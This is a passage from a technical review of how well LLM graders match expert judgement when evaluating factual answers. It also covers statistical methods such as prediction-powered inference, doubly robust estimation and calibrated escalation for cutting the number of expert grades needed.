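Without help, the ten scientists mostly noticed incorrect and incomplete answers. When they went through the list of error types, they also found subtle hallucinations and faulty citations they had overlooked. There was no comparison group, so a second look might have helped even without the list. But a checklist takes little effort to use, and it should also reduce disagreement, since the scientists differed in which errors they cared about most.

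### Lay reviewers

On GPQA, skilled non-experts with web access scored about half as well as experts, so lay reviewers are unlikely to be good judges of specialist facts. They can also do badly on tasks that seem to need no expertise. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared crowd workers' ratings of summaries with expert ratings. On consistency (whether a summary agrees with its source text), the crowd's agreement with the experts, measured by alpha, was −0.35, worse than chance. Gemma 3, a small open model, reached 0.65.

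The crowd workers also had negative agreement with the experts on fluency, the criterion on which a lay screener should be most useful. The two models did no better. Rating fluency on a scale is harder than spotting broken text, so this result doesn't rule out lay screening, but it is a reason to test the screeners before trusting them.

Non-specialists can grade much better when they have the correct answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers, who had no specialised legal training, graded a model's answers to legal questions against the official answers and the relevant documents. Their kappa was 0.88. This suggests that an expert can write the answer key and leave much of the comparison to others. For festuclavine, the key would have to list every known producer and its synonyms, because a lay reviewer wouldn't know that *Neosartorya fumigata* is *A. fumigatus*.

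### Model graders against experts

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For 25 prompts in each field, GPT-4 and the experts chose the better of two answers, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, while the experts agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so the kappas are roughly 0.36 and 0.28 for GPT-4, and 0.50 and 0.44 for the experts.

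GPT-4 reached these figures when the prompt told it to act as an expert. Without that instruction, its agreement was 4 points lower in each field, or one task out of 25. The sample is also too small to show that GPT-4 agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another, since the margin of error on 68% is about 18 points.

The explanations are more informative than the percentages. Dietitians objected to misleading statements about carbohydrates, and a psychologist called one answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems and instead judged whether the answer followed the prompt. It also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred short answers that a client could understand.

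Newer graders have matched experts on some tasks. In *PRBench*, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each had an average kappa of 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.59 between the experts. In *HealthBench*, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on macro F1, which gives equal weight to identifying met and unmet criteria. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme.

The graders in both of these tests had criteria to apply, whereas GPT-4 had to choose the better answer without any. Much of the expert knowledge was already in the criteria, so the improvement since 2024 may come as much from the change in task as from better models. A grader that agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another is only about as useful as one more expert from the same pool, and may be less reliable than a panel's combined verdict.

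Small graders can still miss errors of fact. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) tested two open models, with 14 and 24 billion parameters, as graders of health record summaries. Each found only two of nine hallucinations that experts had identified. Hospitals may prefer such models because they can run them without sending patient data elsewhere.

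### Grading with a reference answer

A grader without a reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge. If a model writes that *Streptomyces* produces festuclavine, the grader can reject this only if it recalls the real producer, or at least that *Streptomyces* doesn't make ergot alkaloids. With the reference "*Aspergillus fumigatus*", it only has to recognize that the two names refer to different organisms. Similarly, the models Niwa and colleagues tested as fact-checkers did much better with the right passage than with no evidence.

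*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models use a reference answer when grading. It tested 13 graders on four question sets, one of which, SciQ, covers science. With the true reference, the graders' accuracy was mostly above 90%. This task was easier than grading vague or partly right answers, because half of the answers matched the reference and half named something else.

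They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer and told the graders to mark against it. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance, because it often rejected answers that matched the reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop almost disappeared when the wrong answer was one the grader had learned as correct. The graders could therefore follow the instructions, but often disregarded a reference that contradicted what they had learned.

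This may matter less for rare facts, since the graders were more likely to follow a false reference about an obscure person than about a famous one. It is a bigger problem for superseded findings, because an older grader that learned the original claim may mark the corrected answer wrong even when the answer key contains the recent correction. Newer graders such as GPT-5 largely avoid this, but a grader that follows the reference closely will also follow a wrong one. Yeadon and colleagues found that giving models a false "certified" answer led them to report errors in correct physics solutions. As graders get better at using the key, the accuracy of the test therefore depends more on experts checking the key.

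Graders with the same reference answer can still disagree about how precise a response has to be. In *Beyond Case Law*, the model grader agreed with the human raters on 88.3% of answers. It rejected another 10.8% that the humans had accepted, sometimes because the answer was true but not specific enough, and accepted only 0.9% that they had rejected. Despite the high agreement, the grader therefore underestimated the tested model's accuracy, passing 62% of the answers while the humans passed 72%. Evaluators can correct such a bias with a small sample of expert grades.

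### Errors that graders share

A grader without a reference answer is least reliable when it lacks the same facts as the model it grades. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 answers wrong, all of them about rare compounds, and the grader has the facts to check only 6 of those 30. If it accepts any plausible answer it can't check, it would pass all 70 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. It would agree with the expert on 76% of the answers but miss 80% of the errors, and it would estimate the model's accuracy at 94% instead of 70%.

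Models often share such gaps because they learn from much of the same text. All three Llama 2 models in the antibiotic study named *Verrucaria* as the source of verrucarin A, so one of them would probably have accepted that answer from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. A more accurate grader may therefore make fewer errors but share more of them with the best models it grades.

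The answer being graded can also mislead a grader that has the necessary knowledge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that model graders made mistakes when grading answers to mathematics problems they could solve on their own. Even when they worked through the problem first, they often repeated the error in the answer they were grading. The researchers then had the grader solve the problem before it saw the answer, and gave it its own solution as a reference. This prevents the answer from influencing the grader's solution, but it can't supply a fact that the grader lacks.

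Adding more graders helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model graders. The correction used earlier for repeated prompts about one compound applies here too:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Because the graders' errors were correlated, ten graders gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would give less information than five independent graders. In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons between systems, a difference that looked statistically significant no longer did once they allowed for shared errors.

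Using a different kind of grader may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions. Even at a high effort setting, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may reflect unstated conventions among the human raters rather than real errors, but either way, the evaluator would not have found them by checking with a second model.

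### A test for replacing a human grader

Researchers often report a kappa or a correlation and leave readers to decide whether the agreement is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that answers that question with a yes or no. It needs at least three human graders and usually 50 to 100 answers.

1. Leave out one human grader and compare the model's verdict on each answer with those of the remaining humans. Do the same for the person left out.
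2. Count the share of answers on which the model matches the others at least as well as that person does (*ρ*<sub>f</sub>), and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model (*ρ*<sub>h</sub>). Ties count towards both.
3. Test statistically whether *ρ*<sub>f</sub> is greater than *ρ*<sub>h</sub> − *ε*, where *ε* is an allowance for the model being cheaper. The model "wins" against that person if it is.
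4. Repeat this for every human grader, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three mycologists and a model grade 100 answers about fungal alkaloids. Compared with the first mycologist, the model agrees better with the other two on 8 answers, worse on 15 and equally well on 77. Then *ρ*<sub>f</sub> is 0.85 and *ρ*<sub>h</sub> is 0.92. With the suggested allowance for experts, 0.2, the model wins comfortably. With an allowance of 0.1, 100 answers are too few for it to win. A model can therefore pass with the suggested allowance while being up to 20 percentage points worse than an expert. When errors are dangerous, an evaluator should choose a smaller allowance, even if experts are expensive.

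The result can also differ between parts of one task. All the models from 2024 that judged images of skin lesions passed on colour but did poorly on shape. On summaries, most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency with the source.

*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test in biology. Its benchmark turns abstracts of new papers into questions, and a model grader scores each answer from 1 to 5 against a reference. Compared with three biology experts, the grader had a winning rate of 0.90, and it did at least as well as a human grader on 82% of answers. A single run with three experts can only give a winning rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the 0.90 is presumably an average.

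This is good evidence that a model can compare biology answers with a reference, but it doesn't show that the model could grade them from memory. It also doesn't show that the references, which another model wrote from the abstracts, were right.

A grader may also pass the test on one kind of answer and fail it on another. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini passed a version of the test on human-written solutions, with a winning rate of 0.60, but its winning rate on model-written solutions was zero. Evaluators should therefore run the test on answers from the kind of model they intend to grade.

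The original procedure needs the same people to grade all the answers, which is often impractical with specialists. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test draws three human grades for each answer, replaces one at random with the model's, and checks how much the panel's alpha falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.60, the alpha with the model included must be reliably above 0.56. About 100 answers are often enough, but each needs at least three human grades. Most HealthBench cases have only two, so they wouldn't qualify.

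The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of the 201 model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed with the standard prompt on four datasets, including one where agreement among the human annotators was high (alpha = 0.90). Few of the tasks were scientific, so these rates don't predict how well a model would grade chemistry or biology, but they show that a model that passes on one task may fail on another.

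On one image dataset with independent correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test can't detect errors that the humans and the model share, and its result means little when the humans barely agree. In simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass when the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

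### Good averages and hard answers

High overall agreement can hide failure on the answers that most need an expert. Suppose a model grader agrees with the experts on 98% of 900 easy answers but on only half of 100 hard ones, which is no better than a coin toss. Its overall agreement is still 93%.

The alternative annotator test has the same weakness. If a tenth of the answers are hard, and the model loses to the expert on all of them but ties on the rest, it trails by 10 points. The model passes if the test uses 100 answers and an allowance of 20 points.

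*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared the marks that three examiners and a group of model graders gave to essays from a Thai bar exam. Everyone gave similar marks on 12 of the 15 items, but on the other three, one examiner's marks were far from those of the other two. Two models had a high overall correlation with that examiner. On the three disputed items, however, their marks fell between that examiner's and those of the other two, so the correlation came from the items on which everyone agreed.

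The items that divide experts may also differ from those that models find hard to judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found only a weak correlation between how difficult summaries were for people to judge and how difficult they were for models, after allowing for quality and strictness. Expert disagreement therefore won't identify every answer that a model grader is likely to misjudge.

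It makes sense to split the results by how far the experts agree, but the comparison has to be fair. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) splits three sets of software engineering ratings this way. In one set, six people rated 400 descriptions of code changes from 0 to 4, and their ratings differed by at least two points on nearly half of the descriptions. GPT-4 appeared to do better than people on these disputed items.

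Much of that lead arose because the original comparison scored GPT-4 against the median of all six ratings but compared people with one another. The median is steadier than any one person's rating, so scoring each person against the median of the others shrank GPT-4's lead. Selecting items because the raters disagreed also makes those raters seem less reliable, and in another dataset, a person put in the model's place gained a similar advantage. The best graders from the original studies did worse than people in all three datasets, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those graders.

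For scientific facts, an evaluator should also report agreement separately for rare and well-known compounds, and for answers that the experts accepted and rejected. A random sample of 100 answers may contain only ten about rare compounds, too few to tell a good grader from a poor one. The evaluator would need to sample more answers about rare compounds, then weight each group by its share of all answers when estimating overall agreement.

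## How few expert grades are enough to estimate accuracy

An evaluator can estimate a model's average accuracy without a grader that is right about every answer. A model grader grades all the answers, and an expert grades a random sample of them. The evaluator then corrects the model grader's average by the average difference between the two sets of grades on the sample. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the model grader is poor. A better model grader reduces the number of expert grades needed for a given precision, but by less than half in most published measurements.

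### The bias of a model grader on its own

Take a grader that passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If *θ* is the share of answers that are really right, the share it passes is

*p* = 0.95*θ* + 0.40(1 − *θ*)

When this grader passes 80% of the answers, *θ* is 0.40/0.55, or about 73%. For any grader that passes a share *s* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, the correction is

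*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders and point out that the direction of the bias depends on the model's true accuracy. The grader in the example overstates accuracy below 89% and understates it above. It would score a model that is right 60% of the time at 73% and one that is right 95% of the time at 92%, so a 35-point gap would measure as 19 points.

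If a model grader's estimate of accuracy is biased, having it mark more answers makes the estimate look more certain without correcting it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems and found that one model grader's 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time.

The correction works only if *s* and *f* are right for the answers being graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it with GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a paper were similar. The researchers estimated its error rates from 164 pairs and had to assume that the same rates held for all 65,704. This assumption is risky with scientific facts, because a grader misses more errors when it lacks the same facts as the model it grades. If the grader in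 the example passed 60% of one model's wrong answers instead of 40%, the correction would give a model with a true accuracy of 73% a score of 83%.

The formula also magnifies random error. Dividing by 0.55 turns a one-point error in *p* into a 1.8-point error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *s* − *f* is small.

### Correcting the average with a random sample

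*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires no assumption about error rates. The estimate is

mean of all the model grades + mean of (expert grade − model grade) on the sample

Suppose a model grader passes 80% of 10,000 answers. An expert grades 200 of them at random and accepts 150, or 75%, while the grader passes 165 of the same 200, or 82.5%. The expert's pass rate is 7.5 points lower, so the method subtracts 7.5 points from the grader's overall 80% and estimates an accuracy of 72.5%. This is below the expert's 75% because the grader passed more of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly too easy. Using the model's grades to correct for this makes the estimate more precise.

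The estimate stays unbiased even with a poor grader because the grader's mean on the sample and its mean on all the answers enter the estimate with opposite signs. These means are equal on average over random samples, so they cancel and leave the true accuracy as the expert would judge it. If the grader passed every answer, the estimate would be the expert's average on the sample. The cancellation depends on drawing the sample at random. If the expert picks answers that look suspicious, the difference between the expert's and the grader's marks on those answers is a poor guide to the rest. The method also does not correct the expert's mistakes.

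A bad grader can still add noise. To prevent this, a later version gives the model grades a weight *λ*:

expert's mean on the sample + *λ* × (grader's mean on all answers − grader's mean on the sample)

With *λ* = 1 this is the basic method, and with *λ* = 0 it uses only the expert grades. The best value depends on how closely the two sets of grades vary together. In the example, the best value is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 73.3%. A grader that tends to pass wrong answers and reject right ones gets a negative weight. Gao and colleagues note that even such a grader can therefore reduce the expert work needed.

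For this grader, the 95% margins of error with 200 expert grades and a very large number of model grades are:

| Method | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Expert sample alone | 6.2 |
| Correction for error rates estimated from the sample | 8.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 1 | 5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best *λ* | 4.9 |

The correction for error rates does worse than ignoring the grader, because it uses the expert's grades only to estimate *s* and *f* and discards their direct evidence about accuracy. Its one advantage is that an evaluator can reuse the error rates for another model if the grader's error rates are the same for both models, whereas prediction-powered inference needs new expert grades for each model.

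Very small samples need care because the evaluator has to estimate *λ* from the same few grades. In simulations in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the standard formulas became noticeably inaccurate with fewer than 20 expert grades. Gao and colleagues also found that the usual significance test could give too many false positives when there were few human grades, and they suggest a permutation test instead.

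### The doubly robust form

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the missing expert grades as a missing-data problem. Statisticians have two standard solutions. They can predict the missing values, or they can give each observed value more weight so that it also represents similar cases that nobody observed. The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two:

*θ̂* = (1/*N*) Σ [*m*<sub>i</sub> + (*δ*<sub>i</sub>/*π*<sub>i</sub>)(*y*<sub>i</sub> − *m*<sub>i</sub>)]

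The sum runs over all *N* answers. For answer *i*, *m*<sub>i</sub> is the expert grade predicted from the model grade, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the actual expert grade, *δ*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the expert graded the answer and 0 otherwise, and *π*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the expert would be asked to grade it. If the expert grades one answer in ten, each difference between the actual and predicted expert grades counts ten times.

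The estimate has this name because it is valid if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. In most missing-data problems both are uncertain. For example, nobody knows exactly why some people didn't answer a survey. Here the evaluator sets the probabilities, so the second condition always holds. When every answer has the same probability, the formula amounts to prediction-powered inference.

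### A formula for the number of expert grades

Kim uses the variance of this estimator to plan a study. The evaluator first decides how many expert grades would be enough without any model grader, and calls this number *n*\*. It is the *effective sample size* that the mix of expert and model grades has to match. If *σ*² is the variance of the expert grades, the target variance is *σ*²/*n*\*. With *n* expert grades and *N* model grades, the variance of the combined estimate is about

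(1/*N*) [*σ*² + ((1 − *π*)/*π*) *σ*²(1 − *R*²)]

where *π* = *n*/*N* and *R*² is the squared correlation between the expert grades and the predictions. The first term is the random error that would remain if the expert graded all *N* answers. The second is the penalty for predicting most of the grades, and it disappears if the predictions are perfect. Setting the whole expression equal to *σ*²/*n*\* and dividing out *σ*² gives

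*N*/*n*\* = *R*² + (*N*/*n*)(1 − *R*²)

and therefore

*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²)

In Kim's main example, *n*\* is 200, *R*² is 0.7 and *N* is 2,000. The formula gives 600/9.3 ≈ 64.5, so the evaluator needs 65 expert grades instead of 200. An oncologist's verdict can cost $42, and at that price the grades would cost about $2,700 instead of $8,400.

Adding model grades reduces *n*, but never below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 in this example. The table shows how many expert grades are needed when *n*\* = 200, which corresponds to a margin of error of about 6 points for a model that is right 70% of the time.

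| *R*² | 400 model grades | 2,000 model grades | Unlimited model grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 178 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.375 | 154 | 130 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

*R*² is much stricter than the agreement rate. For pass–fail grades, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula that in the notation used here is

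*R*² = (*s* − *f*)² *θ*(1 − *θ*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

The grader that passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones agrees with the expert on 85% of the answers, but its *R*² is only 0.375. It would reduce the expert's work from 200 grades to 130. Like kappa, *R*² does not increase with chance agreement, so a grader that passes answers at random has an *R*² of zero and does not reduce the expert's work.

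The main practical difficulty is that the evaluator does not know *R*² in advance and has to estimate it from a pilot study. Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot may give too high an estimate. If the evaluator plans for an *R*² of 0.7 and collects 65 expert grades, but the true value is 0.4, the effective sample size is about 106 instead of 200, and the margin of error is nearly 9 points instead of 6. Planning for an *R*² of 0.5 would require 41 more expert grades and reduce this risk.

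The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Eleven answers about the same compound are not independent, so a test like the antibiotic study would need more expert grades than the formula gives.

### Grading some answers more often than others

Model graders are often reliable on some kinds of answer and poor on others. An evaluator can divide the answers into groups, called *strata*, and have the expert grade a larger share where the model grader is worse. Kim gives an example with two strata of 500 answers each, an *R*² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and a target of *n*\* = 200. The best split needs 94 expert grades, 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second. Grading the same share of both would take about 102. A bad split can add far more grades than the best one saves. For example, a design that grades 150 answers in the first stratum needs another 45 in the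 second to reach the same precision, for a total of 195.

The savings from unequal shares are modest in Kim's other examples too. They reach 12.9% when *R*² is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, but are just over 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. For scientific facts, well-known and rare compounds would be natural strata, but the evaluator would need evidence that the grader's reliability differs that much between them.

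Stratifying the answers can also replace the correction. With a pass–fail grader, the evaluator can put passed answers in one stratum and rejected answers in the other, then have the expert grade the same share of each. If the grader passed 80% of the answers, 200 expert grades would be split into 160 on passed answers and 40 on rejected ones. If the expert accepted 138 of the first group and 7 of the second, the estimated accuracy would be 0.8 × 138/160 + 0.2 × 7/40, or 72.5%. This method is about as precise as using the best *λ*, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate a weight.

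Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this idea with graders that give scores. They sorted answers into ten bins by score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size and averaged only the human grades. On eight comparisons with human preferences, the mean squared error was 7–62% higher without the bins. On a test of whether cited evidence supports a system's answers, it was almost three times as high for one system. Adding the best possible linear correction after binning reduced the error by only another 1–5%, because the bins had already used most of the information in the scores.

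Too many bins can also be a problem when expert grades are scarce. With 100 human grades, ten bins for each of four kinds of task left 30 of the 40 bins with only two grades each, and five bins per task worked better.

Dividing the human grades unequally among the bins was much riskier. When Liu and colleagues used the grader's stated confidence to decide which bins needed more human grades, the error fell for 13 of the 19 systems in the citation test. It halved for one system but rose by 72% for another. For the system with the 72% rise, the grader's stated confidence in the top bin's answers was close to certainty, so this method cut that bin's human grades from 25 to 5, although people accepted only 77% of those answers.

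*Active sampling* gives each answer its own probability of going to the expert. This might be 50% when the grader's confidence is low and 5% when it is high. The doubly robust formula then multiplies the difference between the expert's grade and the predicted grade by 2 in the first case and by 20 in the second. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the evaluator records the probabilities and none of them is zero. But an overconfident grader can make the estimate very unstable, because even one confident error in the sample is multiplied by 20.

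Liu and colleagues tried a version of active sampling designed to work even when confidence levels are wrong. It beat uniform sampling within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat simple proportional sampling from the ten bins for only four. They recommend starting with simple proportional sampling. If the evaluator adjusts the sampling probabilities after seeing some of the expert's grades, the usual confidence intervals may be too narrow. In one of their procedures that used results from a pilot, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time.

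### Why the saving is often limited to half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, any of these corrections can reduce the number of expert grades needed by at most half. This limit holds however many answers the grader grades.

With unlimited model grades, prediction-powered inference makes each expert grade worth as much as 1/(1 − *R*²) expert grades used alone. The first part of the proof shows that no unbiased method does better if grades are pass–fail and the expert's sample is uniformly random. The second part shows that *R*² cannot exceed 0.5 when the grader agrees with the expert at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. Under these conditions, each expert grade is therefore worth at most two used alone.

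If a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, at least half of the answers it rejects are right. For example, if the model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, the grader makes at least 50 errors. If it passes 20 of the wrong answers, it correctly rejects the other 30, but it must also reject at least 30 right answers to reach 50 errors. The same holds however many wrong answers it passes.

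*R*² can be written as a product of two fractions:

*R*² = [(*c* − *w*)/(1 − *w*)] × [(*d* − *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

Here *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, *r* is the share that the grader rejects, *c* is the share of its rejections that are justified, and *d* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The first fraction is at most 0.5 because *c* is at most 0.5, and the second is at most 1 because *d* is at most 1. This argument covers every grader whose rejections contain more wrong answers than a random selection would. Dorner and colleagues cover all possible error rates, including those of graders that do worse than random selection.

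To get close to the limit, the grader in the example would have to catch all 50 wrong answers and reject 50 right answers, which gives an *R*² of 0.47. If it caught only 25 wrong answers and rejected 25 right ones, it would be equally accurate, but its *R*² would be 0.22 and it would save less than a quarter of the expert's work.

The saving is smaller still when the grader and the graded model get the same questions wrong. Dorner and colleagues consider yes–no questions on which the graded model is right whenever the grader is, and also right on some that the grader gets wrong. The grader marks answers by comparing them with its own, so whenever the model is wrong, the grader is wrong too and marks the answer correct. In that case *R*² is at most 1/9, and the grader saves at most 11% of the expert grades. Its uncorrected scores would rank such models in reverse order, because a better model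 disagrees with the grader more often.

### When grading is easier than answering

The limit does not apply if the grader is more accurate than the model. This can happen when a strong model grades a weak one, or when the grader has information that the model lacked, such as a reference answer or search results. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three graders whose prices differed by a factor of at least ten, and found that the information a grader was given mattered more than which grader it was. A reference answer helped on questions with a single answer, but on news summaries, adding a reference summary undid most of the benefit of showing the grader the source article.

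Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit. If the grader makes *ε* times as many errors as the model, where *ε* is at most 1, using it can reduce the number of expert grades needed by a factor of up to 2/*ε*. A grader that makes a fifth as many errors as the model could therefore in principle reduce the expert's work by up to 90%.

The legal test in *Beyond Case Law*, whose grader had reference answers, gives a more realistic figure. The shares of answers on which the grader and people disagreed imply an *R*² of about 0.57. With 2,000 model grades, about 91 human grades would estimate accuracy as precisely as 200 human grades alone. That cuts the human grading by slightly more than half, even though the grader was too strict.

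The advantage shrinks as models improve. A grader with an answer key that is wrong on 3% of answers is far more accurate than a model that is wrong on 30%, but less accurate than a model that is wrong on 2%. When the model is that accurate, the factor-of-two limit applies again. A random sample of expert grades corrects the average for errors in the key only if the experts check the facts themselves instead of grading against the key.

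### Measured savings

Dorner and colleagues used real data on models from 2024 and earlier to calculate the largest possible savings in expert grading. On MMLU, a model grader at most doubled the value of each expert grade, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The increase was often much smaller, even when the grader was stronger than the model it graded. On MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, using GPT-4 as the grader nearly doubled the value of expert grades for some models but never fully doubled it.

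Letting the grader give a probability instead of a pass or fail consistently helped. When Llama 3.1 405B graded MMLU answers this way, expert grades were worth slightly more than twice as much for a model that was 5% less accurate, but less than twice as much for stronger models. Looking at MMLU's 57 subjects separately changed little. When Claude graded the weaker GPT-4, expert grades were worth more than twice as much in only six subjects.

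Dorner and colleagues also found that in earlier applications of prediction-powered inference, the gain in effective sample size was rarely above 50% and always below 100%. A 50% gain means the expert can grade a third fewer answers.

Newer graders can also have a low *R*². In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's choice between two chatbot answers 68% of the time. If each answer wins about half the time, that gives an *R*² of about 0.13, so the grader would reduce the number of human grades needed by at most 13%. This result may not carry over to scientific questions, because preferences are harder to predict than facts, but it shows that a leading model doesn't guarantee a large reduction.

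When comparing two models, the relevant *R*² measures how well the gap between their scores from the grader predicts the gap between their scores from people. Gao and colleagues found that it helps to give both systems the same inputs. Using different texts for two translation systems increased the variance by 11–167% on average, depending on the dataset. Liu and colleagues found that a better estimate of each model's accuracy doesn't necessarily give a better ranking, so an evaluator who mainly wants to choose a model should plan the evaluation around the comparison.

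### Accepting a small bias

The factor-of-two limit applies only to unbiased methods. Shen and colleagues accept a small bias to reduce random error. Their method estimates the model's failure rate and the grader's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that is plausible given the expert's grades. This prevents a few unusual grades from producing an absurd estimate of the grader's reliability.

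On tests of toxic comments and unsafe answers, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't use strata. That is equivalent to having about 10% more expert grades. A version that also sorted answers by the grader's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with few expert grades. With many grades, random error is already small, and bias from wrong limits on the error rates can outweigh the benefit.

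A grader that passes too many wrong answers adds little information, whatever method is used to analyze its grades. In *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini graded a small model's answers to questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. It passed 88% of the right answers, but also 43% of the wrong ones. Adding 5,000 of its grades to 200 human grades, and allowing for its error rates, narrowed the 95% interval for the small model's accuracy only from 12.5 to 11.5 percentage points. The average error of the estimate stayed at 2.3 points.

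The formula for *R*² predicts almost exactly this result. It gives an *R*² of about 0.15 for this grader, which should narrow the interval by 7–8%. The 5,000 model grades narrowed the interval about as much as 35 more human grades would have.

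## Choosing which answers and questions the expert sees

A random sample of expert grades is enough to estimate a model's average accuracy, but a curator needs reliable verdicts on individual compound–fungus pairs. *Escalation* is a way to get them without an expert reading every answer. A model grader marks all the answers, and the expert grades those where the grader's verdict is uncertain.

### Setting the threshold

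Escalation requires a grader that gives a confidence with each verdict. The evaluator sets a threshold, keeps the verdicts above it and sends the remaining answers to the expert. However, the grader's confidence can be unreliable. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo choose the better of two summaries and kept only the choices with a confidence of at least 90%. The kept choices reached 90% agreement with people in only 42% of 1,000 repeated trials.

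Jung and colleagues instead set the threshold on examples that people have already graded:

1. Collect human verdicts on a random sample of cases (500 in their main tests), and record the grader's verdict and confidence on each.
2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999. Count the verdicts above it (*n*) and how many of them are wrong (*k*).
3. Work out the highest true error rate that is still plausible given *n* and *k*.
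4. Lower the threshold in small steps, and stop before this plausible maximum exceeds the target.

The plausible maximum in step 3 is the highest error rate at which the chance of *k* or fewer errors in *n* verdicts is still at least *δ*, often 5%. Suppose the target error rate is 5%. If the grader makes no mistakes above the threshold, the evaluator needs at least 59 verdicts there, because a grader that is wrong 5% of the time has just under a 5% chance of getting 59 in a row right. If 350 of the 500 examples are above the threshold, at most ten may be wrong, which is an observed error rate of just under 3%.

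The search can try many thresholds without the usual increase in the chance that one passes by luck, because the order is fixed in advance and the search stops at the first failure. It can select a threshold whose true error rate is above the target only if the first such threshold in the order passes, and the probability of that is at most *δ*.

Suppose that, of 1,000 answers, the grader's verdicts on 700 are above the threshold and the expert reviews the other 300. At an error rate of at most 5%, the 700 would contain up to 35 wrong verdicts on average, which is 3.5% of the whole set if the expert is always right. The limit applies to the underlying rate, so an unlucky batch could contain 45 wrong verdicts. About one calibration in 20 may also set the threshold too low.

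At $42 per verdict, reviewing 300 answers instead of 1,000 saves about $29,000. But grading 500 separate calibration examples costs about $21,000, which cancels most of the saving unless the same threshold is used for many more answers. With 10,000 answers, the expert would grade 3,500 in total, including the calibration examples. A smaller calibration set is cheaper but often fails to certify a good grader. For example, a grader that is wrong on only 2% of its confident verdicts has about a 30% chance of getting 59 in a row right.

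### How many verdicts a grader can keep

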